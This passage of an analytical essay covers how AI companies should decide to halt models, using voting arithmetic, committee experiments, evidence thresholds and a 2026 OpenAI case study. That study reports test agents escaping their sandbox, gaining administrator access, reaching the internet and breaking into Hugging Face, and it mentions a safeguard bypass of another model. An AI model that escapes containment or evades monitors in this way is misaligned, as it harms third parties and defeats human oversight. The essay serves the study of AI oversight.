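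This applies to an emergency if we treat the halt as the project. In the table, members are assumed to judge independently, each recognising a real threat 80% of the time and mistaking a false alarm for a threat 20% of the time.

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of stopping a real threat | Chance of halting over a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 20% |
| Either of two people | 96% | 36% |
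| Both of two people | 64% | 4% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 67% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Two such officers who must both sign a release would approve a dangerous model only 4% of the time. But if a halt also needs both signatures, they would fail to stop a real threat 36% of the time, nearly twice as often as one officer acting alone. A company that wants to avoid disasters should therefore make it easier to stop a model than to release one. It can do this by requiring fewer votes to halt than to release, whether or not the chair has any special power.

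Sah and Stiglitz also considered delay. Members who study a case at the same time and report only yes or no can decide faster than a chain of officers who each wait for the one below. Discussion takes longer, especially if members talk in separate calls. If each of five members needs ten minutes to explain a view, a joint call takes 50 minutes, while separate calls between every pair take 200 minutes in total.

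### What experiments found

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve with the impression that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan tested that impression on students, most of them Princeton undergraduates, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000).

In the first of two experiments, a hundred students drew balls from a computer-simulated urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, without warning, the urn became 70% red or 70% blue, and the students had to say which. They could draw up to 40 balls before answering. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer and lost one for each draw between the change and their answer, with a similar penalty for answering before the change. Each student played 30 rounds alone and 60 in a group of five.

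In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, and individuals 84.3%. Groups also scored higher, 86.8 points against 83.7. Groups waited 6.6 draws before deciding and individuals 6.4, a difference that could easily be chance. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each type of play, to allow for learning, the gap in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

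The gain is much smaller than Condorcet's formula would suggest. Five independent people who are each right 84.3% of the time would reach a correct majority 97% of the time. But the students all watched the same balls being drawn from the urn, so an unlucky run of draws misled all of them. And once three or four students agreed, the rest usually gave way at once, even when the rules required only a majority.

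The second experiment replaced the urn with a simulated economy. Students set interest rates for twenty simulated quarters and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% after a hidden shock. The average score was 88.3 for groups and 85.3 for individuals. Groups made their first change in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals. Groups took no longer to react: they took 2.3 quarters, and individuals took 2.45.

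Blinder and Morgan concluded that groups are not slower, but they measured speed by how much data a group needed before it acted. Nobody put the students under time pressure or timed them systematically, and the two economists were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. A group could argue for ten minutes over the seventh ball without lowering its score. A ten-minute delay matters in an AI incident, so the result doesn't show that a committee can match a chair's speed. Groups did make fewer mistakes from about the same amount of evidence. Individuals might also have gained from waiting, since Blinder and Morgan believed that the students generally answered too soon.

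Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) ran a similar interest-rate game with economics students and also found that committees of five did better than individuals, partly because they outvoted bad players and partly because members learned from each other's choices. In an earlier version of the study, *Committees versus individuals* (2002), the advantage did not seem to depend on members being able to discuss the decision. If that holds more widely, a company could get much of the benefit by having members read the logs and vote separately, without waiting until everyone can join a call.

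Two recent studies looked more directly at when groups stop gathering evidence. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, found that majority rule led to faster and less accurate decisions, and that groups did better overall when they had to be unanimous. Blinder and Morgan had found almost no difference in accuracy between the two rules, so the rule's effect probably depends on the task. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, argue from theory and an experiment that, under some conditions, people vote for their group to acquire more information than they would pay for individually. The extra information could be useful before a release, but gathering it during an incident takes time.

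*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) tested whether a committee does better with a leader by repeating the interest-rate game with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1. In half the sessions or slightly more, the student with the best individual score led the group, announcing its decisions, breaking ties and earning double points.

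Leaders made no detectable difference. Groups of four improved on their members' earlier individual scores by 8.7 points without a leader and 8.6 with one, and groups of eight improved by 10.3 and 10.2. The leaders had outscored the others by 10.8 points on average when playing alone, so weak leaders don't explain the result. Ties were rare, so the casting vote seldom mattered, which is a reason not to expect much from a chair whose only special power is to break ties.

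But the experiment did not test a chair who acts before the others arrive. Blinder and Morgan noted that they had studied only normal decisions and that leaders might matter more in a crisis. A field experiment also suggests that leaders can help. In *The Value of Leadership*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2022) studied 281 teams, 1,273 people in all, and encouraged randomly chosen teams to pick a leader before they began. Those teams were substantially more likely to finish the task, an escape room, as CESifo's *Take me to Your Leader* describes. Teams in an escape room have to divide up work and share discoveries, and in that respect they are more like an incident team than students setting an interest rate are. Still, these leaders worked with their teams and did not decide in their absence.

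In the urn and interest-rate games, as in an AI emergency, noisy signals arrive one after another, and the players must decide whether something has really changed, knowing that both waiting and acting too soon carry risks. But the differences are large. The students agreed on the goal, knew the scoring rule and practised dozens of times. Most of them were strangers, and none had an employer hoping for a particular answer. In the first hour of an incident, people may disagree even about what counts as harm, and the model may have tampered with the evidence. The experiments are good grounds for expecting a committee to be somewhat more accurate than its chair, but a poor basis for estimating how much more accurate it would be in a real emergency.

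### A worked comparison

In an invented example, an alert has an even chance of being a real threat. A real threat does one unit of harm an hour until somebody decides what to do, and another 100 units if the decider wrongly treats it as a false alarm. A lasting halt over a false alarm does 20 units of harm. The chair decides after one hour and is right 80% of the time. The five-member committee decides after 24 hours and is right 94.2% of the time, which is the figure Condorcet's theorem gives for a majority vote if the members judge independently and each is as accurate as the chair.

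For the chair acting alone:

- If the threat is real, the first hour costs 1. The chair misses the threat one time in five, which adds 20 on average, for a total of 21.
- If the alarm is false, the chair wrongly halts the model one time in five, at an average cost of 4.
- Each case is equally likely, so the expected loss is half of 21 plus half of 4, or 12.5.

For the committee acting alone:

- If the threat is real, the delay costs 24, and the committee's 5.8% chance of missing it adds 5.8, for a total of 29.8.
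- If the alarm is false, a 5.8% chance of a wrong halt costs 1.2.
- The expected loss is half of 29.8 plus half of 1.2, or 15.5.

The chair does better despite making more than three times as many mistakes. Delay accounts for 12 of the committee's 15.5 units, so even a committee that never erred would barely beat the chair. Meeting sooner would reduce the committee's total by half a unit per hour, because the threat is real only half the time. The committee would beat the chair if it decided within about 18 hours. It would also do better, even after 24 hours, if the chair's accuracy fell below about 75%, perhaps from tiredness.

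The company can use both a single decider and a committee. Suppose the chair decides after one hour whether to order a provisional halt, and the committee independently makes the lasting decision after 24 hours. A mistaken halt that ends when the committee decides causes a loss of 2.

- If the threat is real, the chair stops it after one hour four times in five and leaves it running for 24 hours one time in five, for an average cost of 5.6. The committee's own errors add 5.8, for a total of 11.4.
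- If the alarm is false, the chair's mistaken halts cost 0.4 on average and the committee's cost 1.2, for a total of 1.6.
- The expected loss is half of 11.4 plus half of 1.6, or 6.5.

When the chair decides first and the committee reviews the decision afterward, the expected loss is about half what it is when the chair decides alone, and well under half what it is when the committee decides alone. The chair prevents most of the harm from delay, and the committee corrects most of the chair's errors before they do much harm.

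The 94.2% figure is the assumption that most needs testing, because it requires independent members. The table repeats the calculation, first for a committee that shares the chair's judgement half the time, and then with the accuracy Blinder and Morgan measured in the urn experiment, which was 84.3% for one person and 89.3% for a group. Everything else stays the same.

| | Independent members | Judgement shared half the time | Urn experiment's accuracy |
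|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, chair alone after 1 hour | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Expected loss, committee alone after 24 hours | 15.5 | 19.7 | 18.4 |
| Expected loss, provisional halt and then committee | 6.5 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Latest the committee can decide and still beat the chair | 18 hours | 9.5 hours | 7 hours |

In the Saturday-night case, the full committee can meet nine hours after the alert. That is easily soon enough if the members judge independently, barely soon enough if they share the chair's judgement half the time, and too late if their accuracy matches that in the urn experiment. The provisional halt has the lowest loss in every column, but its advantage over the chair deciding alone shrinks from 6 units to 1.8 and then to 1. If the members copied the chair's view the next day, the advantage would disappear.

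The harm from each kind of mistake also affects how many votes a lasting halt should need. Each vote to halt from a member who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of a real threat by four, and each vote against divides them by four. If two members vote to halt and three vote against, the odds are one to four. A halt is still the better choice, because missing a threat does five times as much harm as a wrong lasting halt. Sah and Stiglitz's method therefore sets the best threshold for a halt at two votes out of five, so four members would have to agree to keep the model running.

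The chair could bring the expected loss below 6.5 too, by halting the model after every such alert without trying to judge whether it was real. The expected loss would fall to 5.0 if half of the alerts were still real threats. A needless halt until the committee meets causes a loss of only 2 units, while leaving a real threat running until then causes a loss 23 units greater than stopping it after the first hour.

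## When one person may act: triggers, thresholds and limits

Halting the model after every alert did best in that example because half of the alerts were real and a needless halt did little harm. A real monitoring system may raise many false alarms for each real threat, and if a chair switched a model off three times a week, engineers would soon look for ways around the order. A company that gives its chair an emergency power therefore has to write down which events count, how strong the evidence must be, whether the committee must be out of reach, who declares the emergency, and what the chair may then do.

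### What counts as an emergency

OpenAI's fast-track, which speeds up the SAG without replacing it, applies in "the rare case that a risk of severe harm rapidly develops". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, or whether "rapidly" means minutes or, as in its 2023 example, months.

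Meta's Oversight Board has a much looser trigger. It can expedite a case in "exceptional circumstances, including when content could result in urgent real-world consequences". The word "including" leaves the list open, "could" sets no minimum probability, and a consequence can be urgent without being large.

Suppose a model has entered an electricity company's control system and is cutting power across three states, and the company has phoned to confirm it. If we apply the Oversight Board's wording to models instead of posts, that meets both triggers. The Saturday-night alert is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's wording, the chair would have to argue that some collected passwords and one outside connection create a risk of thousands of deaths. An escaped model might do that much damage, but a colleague could reply just as reasonably that no such risk had developed yet. Under the Oversight Board's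 wording, the alert qualifies easily, but so would nearly every other alert, including one caused by an engineer who mistyped a server's address.

OpenAI's definition can also exclude a clear emergency. If a small accounting firm confirms that a model is deleting its files, somebody should stop the model at once, even though the damage may never exceed a million dollars. OpenAI deliberately set the threshold high and deals with smaller harms in other ways. But if a company used the same definition for a chair's emergency power, the chair could not act in a case like this.

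The Oversight Board's loose wording does little harm because it only leads to a faster decision by a panel. Meta must also describe the circumstances to several co-chairs, who can refuse the case. In a rule that let one person act alone, the same wording would leave almost everything to that person's judgment.

A list of observable events would work better than either phrase. It might include a model using a password that nobody gave it, copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), switching off a monitor, or connecting to an unauthorised machine. An engineer can often check within minutes whether one of these seems to have happened, without estimating how much damage could follow. But a list omits whatever its writers failed to foresee. A company could add a general clause for unforeseen dangers, with tighter limits, such as requiring the consent of a second committee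 member.

### How sure the chair must be

The strength of evidence needed for a halt depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if the chair ignores a real threat, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Leaving the model running has an expected loss of *pL*. Halting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The chair should halt when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

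With the earlier figures for a lasting decision, *C* = 20 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. A chair who thinks an alert has a 20% chance of being real should still halt the model.

The formula assumes that a halt prevents the whole loss. If the model has already sent out half of the passwords, so that a halt would save only 50 units, the threshold rises to 20/70, or 29%. The formula also counts the harm from a halt only when the threat is false. If customers lose 20 units' worth of service whether or not the threat is real, the chair should halt when 100*p* exceeds 20, so the threshold is 20%.

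The threshold varies much more with the kind of halt. The second row of the table uses the figures from the earlier example of a provisional halt, in which the committee decides after 24 hours. The first and last rows use invented figures on the same scale.

| Action | Cost if needless | Loss prevented if the threat is real | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one suspicious activity | 1 | 100 | 1% |
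| Halt the model until the committee decides | 2 | 23 | 8% |
| Halt the model indefinitely | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Withdraw a service that hospitals depend on | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A provisional halt needs weaker evidence than a lasting one because it causes much less disruption, even though it also prevents less harm. If the harm prevented and the disruption both build up steadily, doubling the wait for committee review doubles both, so the length of the wait doesn't change how much evidence is needed, although a longer wait makes a wrong decision more damaging.

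Estimating *p* is the hard part, and the monitor's accuracy can mislead people. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of real threats and only 1% of harmless sessions, and one session in a thousand is a real threat. Among 100,000 sessions, it would flag 90 of the 100 real threats and 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions. Only about 8% of alerts would be real, which barely justifies a provisional halt.

A company that adopts a low threshold should explain the threshold to its staff beforehand. If colleagues treat every needless halt as a mistake, the chair will start waiting until nearly certain, whatever the rule requires. The rule probably shouldn't contain a percentage, because nobody can tell an 8% chance from a 17% chance in an emergency. Wording such as "credible evidence that a listed event may have happened" would be easier to apply.

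OpenAI acted on a low standard of evidence in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later found that Astra had reached that level, but neither that finding nor a finding that Astra was harmless would prove whether the standard was right. That depends on whether the probability of critical capabilities was above the threshold for acting when the company decided.

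### A trigger that needs no chair

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, also from August 2026, probably sets the threshold lower still, and no officer has to invoke it. The rule calls for a pause unless the paged teams can conclusively clear the alarm in time, so an unresolved argument ends in a pause. Whoever wants to continue therefore has to make the case, whereas normally that falls to whoever wants to stop.

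OpenAI does not define "conclusively". If the teams wanted to be 99% sure before clearing an alert, they would pause whenever *p* was above 1%. Under the formula, that threshold makes sense if missing a real threat would do at least 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. That ratio is plausible for the cases the rule covers, because the teams pause a training run or an evaluation, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes, and customers lose nothing that night. It would be much less plausible for pausing a product with millions of users.

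Only a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the rule, so the teams don't have to disprove every oddity in the logs. OpenAI's target for issuing the alert adds another 30 minutes, so a model could keep running for about an hour. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and since November work has stopped automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If deciding to give that instruction takes 30 minutes, the decision accounts for nearly all the delay. An automatic stop removes the time spent deciding, but it suits only events that a machine can recognise reliably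 and that should never happen in normal work.

Neither arrangement helps when the evidence doesn't come from the monitor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* recounts that in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. A company might learn of such a finding in an email from a customer, a journalist or an official, which wouldn't set off a pager. Somebody would have to read the email, judge whether it was credible and decide what to do that night. A chair's emergency power would help most in cases like this.

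### When the committee cannot act in time

A rule that lets the chair act only when the other members are unreachable would block or delay emergency action in the invented case. All four members might well answer their phones on the Saturday night, but they still couldn't decide as a full committee until 8 a.m., because they would need to read the logs and join a call. The rule would forbid the chair to act in the meantime. If nobody answered, the chair would have to spend the first half hour proving it.

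The rule could instead allow the chair to act when serious harm may happen before a quorum can see the evidence and vote. The chair would have to summon the members when giving the order, and would lose the power once a quorum had joined. Requiring an immediate summons also removes an incentive to delay the call, since a chair who delayed would be breaking the rule.

The Oversight Board's bylaws normally require two days' notice for remote meetings of the full board, but waive it in an "imminent emergency". A majority of all members must take part, or the meeting adjourns. If a committee deciding whether to stop a running AI model used the same rule, an adjournment would leave the model running. The committee would need a rule that a provisional halt continues if too few members attend.

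The bylaws also contain a useful standard for one person acting on behalf of several. The lead co-chair must carry out the co-chairs' wishes where they have expressed them, and should otherwise decide as they would have if consulted. At an AI company, this standard would prevent a chair who lost a committee vote from reversing it alone. If the committee had read certain logs and voted four to one on Friday to keep the model in use, the chair could not halt it on Saturday without new evidence.

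### Who declares the emergency

A chair who both declares an emergency and uses the resulting power decides how far that power extends. Vaguely worded rules make this problem worse. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have disputed the scope of their chair's emergency power.

In a crisis, a consul of the Roman Republic, normally at the Senate's request, named a dictator, who held exceptional powers for no more than six months. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, drew from this the principle that whoever declares an emergency should not wield the emergency powers. Because others appointed him, a dictator could not invent a crisis in order to rule. Scholars still disagree about the office, and van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, disputes a common belief about the dictator's powers, so Rome illustrates the principle better than it shows that the principle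 works.

In an AI company, the security engineer on call could declare that a listed event seems to have happened, and the chair could then decide whether to halt the model. But a halt would then require both people to agree. If each recognises a real threat 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, the pair would stop only 64% of real threats.

The company can recover most of this loss by authorising several people to make the declaration. Suppose any one of three engineers may do it, and everyone judges independently. At least one of the three would recognise a real threat 99% of the time, so a real threat would lead to a halt 79% of the time, almost as often as if the chair acted alone. The share of false alarms that led to a halt would fall from 20% to about 10%. These figures are optimistic, because the engineers would all be looking at the same logs. If the chair set their pay, they could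 not be relied on to judge independently. A chair who wanted an emergency declared could also phone the three in turn until one agreed, so the company should record refusals as well as declarations.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, put more weight on ensuring that somebody can always stop the model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He compared containment to an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person "pause or shut down a model mid-task".

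A company can meet Nadella's "always" requirement and still limit when each person may use the brake. He was describing what the system must make possible. The brake has to work at every minute of the day, and in his account the controls must sit outside the model so that it cannot tamper with them. He did not specify who should have the authority, how much evidence that person needs or who may restart the model. A company could therefore let one officer pause a suspicious activity immediately and require a separate declaration by someone else only for wider measures, such as withdrawing the model from all customers.

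### Should the power cover only stopping?

The threshold formula gives a strong reason to exclude releases from the decisions the chair may make alone. Suppose releasing a model tonight, instead of waiting for the committee, gains 1 unit if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. The release is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 1/101, so the chair would have to be about 99% sure the model was safe. One person reading test results late at night will seldom have good grounds to be that confident. A release is also harder to undo than a halt, because the committee can restart a halted model in the morning but can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

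However, the committee cannot undo every decision to stop something. If the chair deletes the only copy of a model's weights, the committee cannot restore the model. Switching off a server may erase evidence in its memory that the committee needs, whereas disconnecting it from the network would usually preserve that evidence. A safer rule would list the reversible measures the chair may take, such as disconnecting servers, pausing training and suspending access. It would need to cover only things that are already running, because a launch that requires the committee's approval already has to wait for it.

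A halt can do harm while it lasts, even if the company later reverses it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all users because it saw no other way to comply. The order came after someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but it also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that about 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme.

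A few days before it lifted the controls on 30 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. There were around 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The halt was reversible, but many defenders went without the model for about two weeks while attackers could keep using other tools. A government gave this order, but a committee chair who withdrew the same model would cause the same loss.

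This is a good argument for limiting halts, but a weaker one for letting the chair release models. In the table, the threshold for withdrawing an essential service is 50%, compared with 8% for an ordinary provisional halt. A chair facing a 20% risk from an essential service should therefore look for a narrower measure, such as suspending one customer's account or cutting off the model's access to outside tools. The company can also prepare substitutes. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June. If the committee approves an older model in advance as a replacement for each important service, the chair won't have to approve one during the incident.

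A chair who could only order halts would also be unable to lift a mistaken one. Suppose that at 11:40 p.m., twenty minutes after the order, an engineer writes that the outside connection belonged to Friday's test. The forty servers would still stay idle until the urgent session at 1 a.m., or until 8 a.m. if nobody could arrange one. That delay is usually acceptable for an internal coding tool, especially since a model that has collected passwords might have written the engineer's message itself.

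### An urgent security fix

Security fixes are the hardest case when an officer acting alone can only stop things. Suppose attackers are using a flaw in a released model's safeguards to break into companies, and engineers have a fix ready at midnight. Deploying it is a release decision, so the officer can't make it alone, but the attackers can keep using the flaw until the fix is approved and deployed.

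Acting in haste can also cause harm. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in November 2026 technical teams in many organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some of their patches caused system failures. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described flawed patches that broke banks and airlines. These patches changed ordinary software, not AI models, so they are only indirect evidence. But a retrained model's behaviour may be even harder to predict than a patched program's.

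The chair can often suspend the vulnerable feature until the committee has reviewed the fix, instead of releasing it immediately. Suspension stops the attackers at least as quickly as the fix would, and it requires no power to release anything. The difficulty remains only where people cannot do without the service for a few hours.

For those cases, the company could let the chair approve a fix that only restricts what the model does, such as a filter that blocks more requests, provided that the engineers can remove it. Such a filter is technically a release, but its effect is closer to a partial halt, and the worst result is probably that some legitimate users get refusals until morning. For models at the High level, OpenAI's required security practices already include procedures for returning systems to an earlier state. A retrained model shouldn't qualify, because retraining can add abilities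 as well as remove them.

During an attack, a company might also want to give defenders a powerful model that no committee has reviewed, because the model could find the flaw the attackers are using. Waiting might do as much damage as a dangerous release, in which case the formula implies that the chair should release the model if the risk is below 50%. But the result depends on the chair's estimate of that risk, and nobody has yet examined the model. An attacker might also stage the emergency to get the model released. The company would do better to call the urgent session, which in the invented case could vote two and a half hours after the alert.

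## OpenAI in 2026: who could stop the models, and when they did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and had twice investigated and let the tests continue. After the break-in, the company stopped a large part of its own research, some of it for weeks. OpenAI has published exact times for many of these events, but has seldom given the names or even the job titles of the people who made the decisions. Any judgment about whether an officer with emergency powers would have helped therefore rests partly on inference.

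### From the first signs to the disclosure

Most of the known facts come from OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check the key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, separately assessed how the models had behaved. The account of how the staff behaved is OpenAI's own. Also on 26 August, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* what the company still hadn't disclosed.

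On 12 May, during training, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. It used access OpenAI had given it to leave the note on an internal server that stored software packages, where other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone stopping a run as a result.

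On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that something inside the research network was scanning it for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". They do not seem to have known that agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before.

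The agents' heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found programs that could run commands and an administrator account that no human had set up. They took the server offline, kept its storage for investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, reported the main one to the software's developer, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they later used a flaw that nobody at the company had known about.

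The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Not For Private Gain counts about 700 agents that took part, out of some 1,200 that had been exchanging messages.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own models. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, but they still saw no link to the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

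### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

After investigating the second alert, the responders acted quickly. On 20 July OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test altogether. It also paused its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that it then reviewed the paused work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

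Stopping the models took much longer than deciding to stop them. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for research did most of the damage. The company reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July. It stopped the remaining training and use of the experimental model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. If a chair had ordered the whole family shut down on 20 July, the last version might still have run for nine more days.

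Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, interviewed several outside experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported them. He noted that this could be disputed, because the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. It stopped developing the research model that week, but described this as part of its response to the incident, not as a requirement of the framework. Outsiders could not tell whether the SAG had judged the model to be below Critical or had never judged it.

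OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

The decision about Astra, a different model, followed the framework more closely. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and test results from "the past few days". OpenAI then paused only part of its work on Astra, because some training and evaluation already met the stricter security requirements.

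Whether the framework allowed OpenAI to continue depends on how one interprets an uncertain result. The framework requires a halt to development when a model has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had found only that Astra might have. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out the highest level of danger should act as if the model had reached it. OpenAI did something in between, and the framework has no rule for that case.

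By 18 August OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, discussed the changes with reporters. Glaese said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company gave no date for resuming. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold and two days after publishing its report on the incident.

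On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it was improvising the safeguards instead. The objection seems right about the order of events. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt, because the framework asks for "specified" safeguards and the company had by then described several, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. But OpenAI both wrote the standard during the emergency and judged that it had met it.

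GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, including one in which a model searched the internet for other people's leaked access keys (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models.

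OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This reason differed from the one in August. The framework ranks models by dangerous ability, and a model can do badly in an alignment test without being more capable than the last one. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). By then OpenAI had moved frontier training into offline environments, as it described on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

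### Who took the decisions

The table lists the decisions in order. The last column shows gaps in what OpenAI and the press have published, and internal records may well fill them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who is known to have made it | What the Preparedness Framework required | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | No known stop after a team saw agents on the internet | An unnamed internal team made the observation | No specific rule on stopping a training run | Whom the team told |
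| 27 June | Let ExploitGym continue | On-call staff gave the advice | No specific rule on stopping a test | Who received the advice |
| 5 July | Take the server offline | Incident responders, it seems | Staff on call to handle security incidents, for models at the High level | Whether anyone proposed stopping the tests too |
| 7 July | Resume cyber evaluations | Nobody named | No specific rule on restarting a test | Who approved it, and what they knew |
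| 20–29 July | End ExploitGym, pause research with tools, shut down the model family | Responders took the first steps; teams reported to executives | A halt to development only if a model is Critical | Who ordered the wider pause; whether the SAG assessed the model |
| July–August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Nobody named | The same | Who began the pause and who ended it |
| 6 August | Conclude that Astra might be Critical, and pause some work | "We" | The SAG judges the level; Leadership decides | Who took part |
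| By 18 August | Hold the largest training run | Two research executives explained it | A halt to development only if a model is Critical | Who ordered the hold |
| 28 August | Restart that run | Nobody named | Specified safeguards first, if the model is Critical | Whether the SAG or the SSC agreed |
| September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety gave the reason | Normally a recommendation from the SAG, then a decision by Leadership | Who had the final word |
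| November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Nobody named | The same | What the reviewers concluded |

OpenAI's technical report mentions the SAG and the SSC only in its closing paragraphs, where the company says its safety governance processes have reviewed the investigation and the repairs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC was involved in the events before the break-in, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

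The experimental model may have escaped the committee's attention because OpenAI never intended to release it and only a small number of staff worked with it. It had no launch date, which would have required someone to write a report and someone else to read it. The committee's best-known power is to halt releases, so it could easily have had no occasion to discuss this model.

### The people who write the risk reports

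The SAG also depends on information from others, and during these events OpenAI reorganised the people who supply much of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds detail to the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, while OpenAI says the team still has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

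In both accounts, a different specialist is responsible for each kind of danger. The accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

The reports might get better if risk specialists sit with the engineers. The Next Web points out that these specialists may learn of a problem sooner, and that a central risk team can become the place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. But specialists who sit with the engineers may also find it harder to write an unwelcome report about their colleagues' work a week before a launch.

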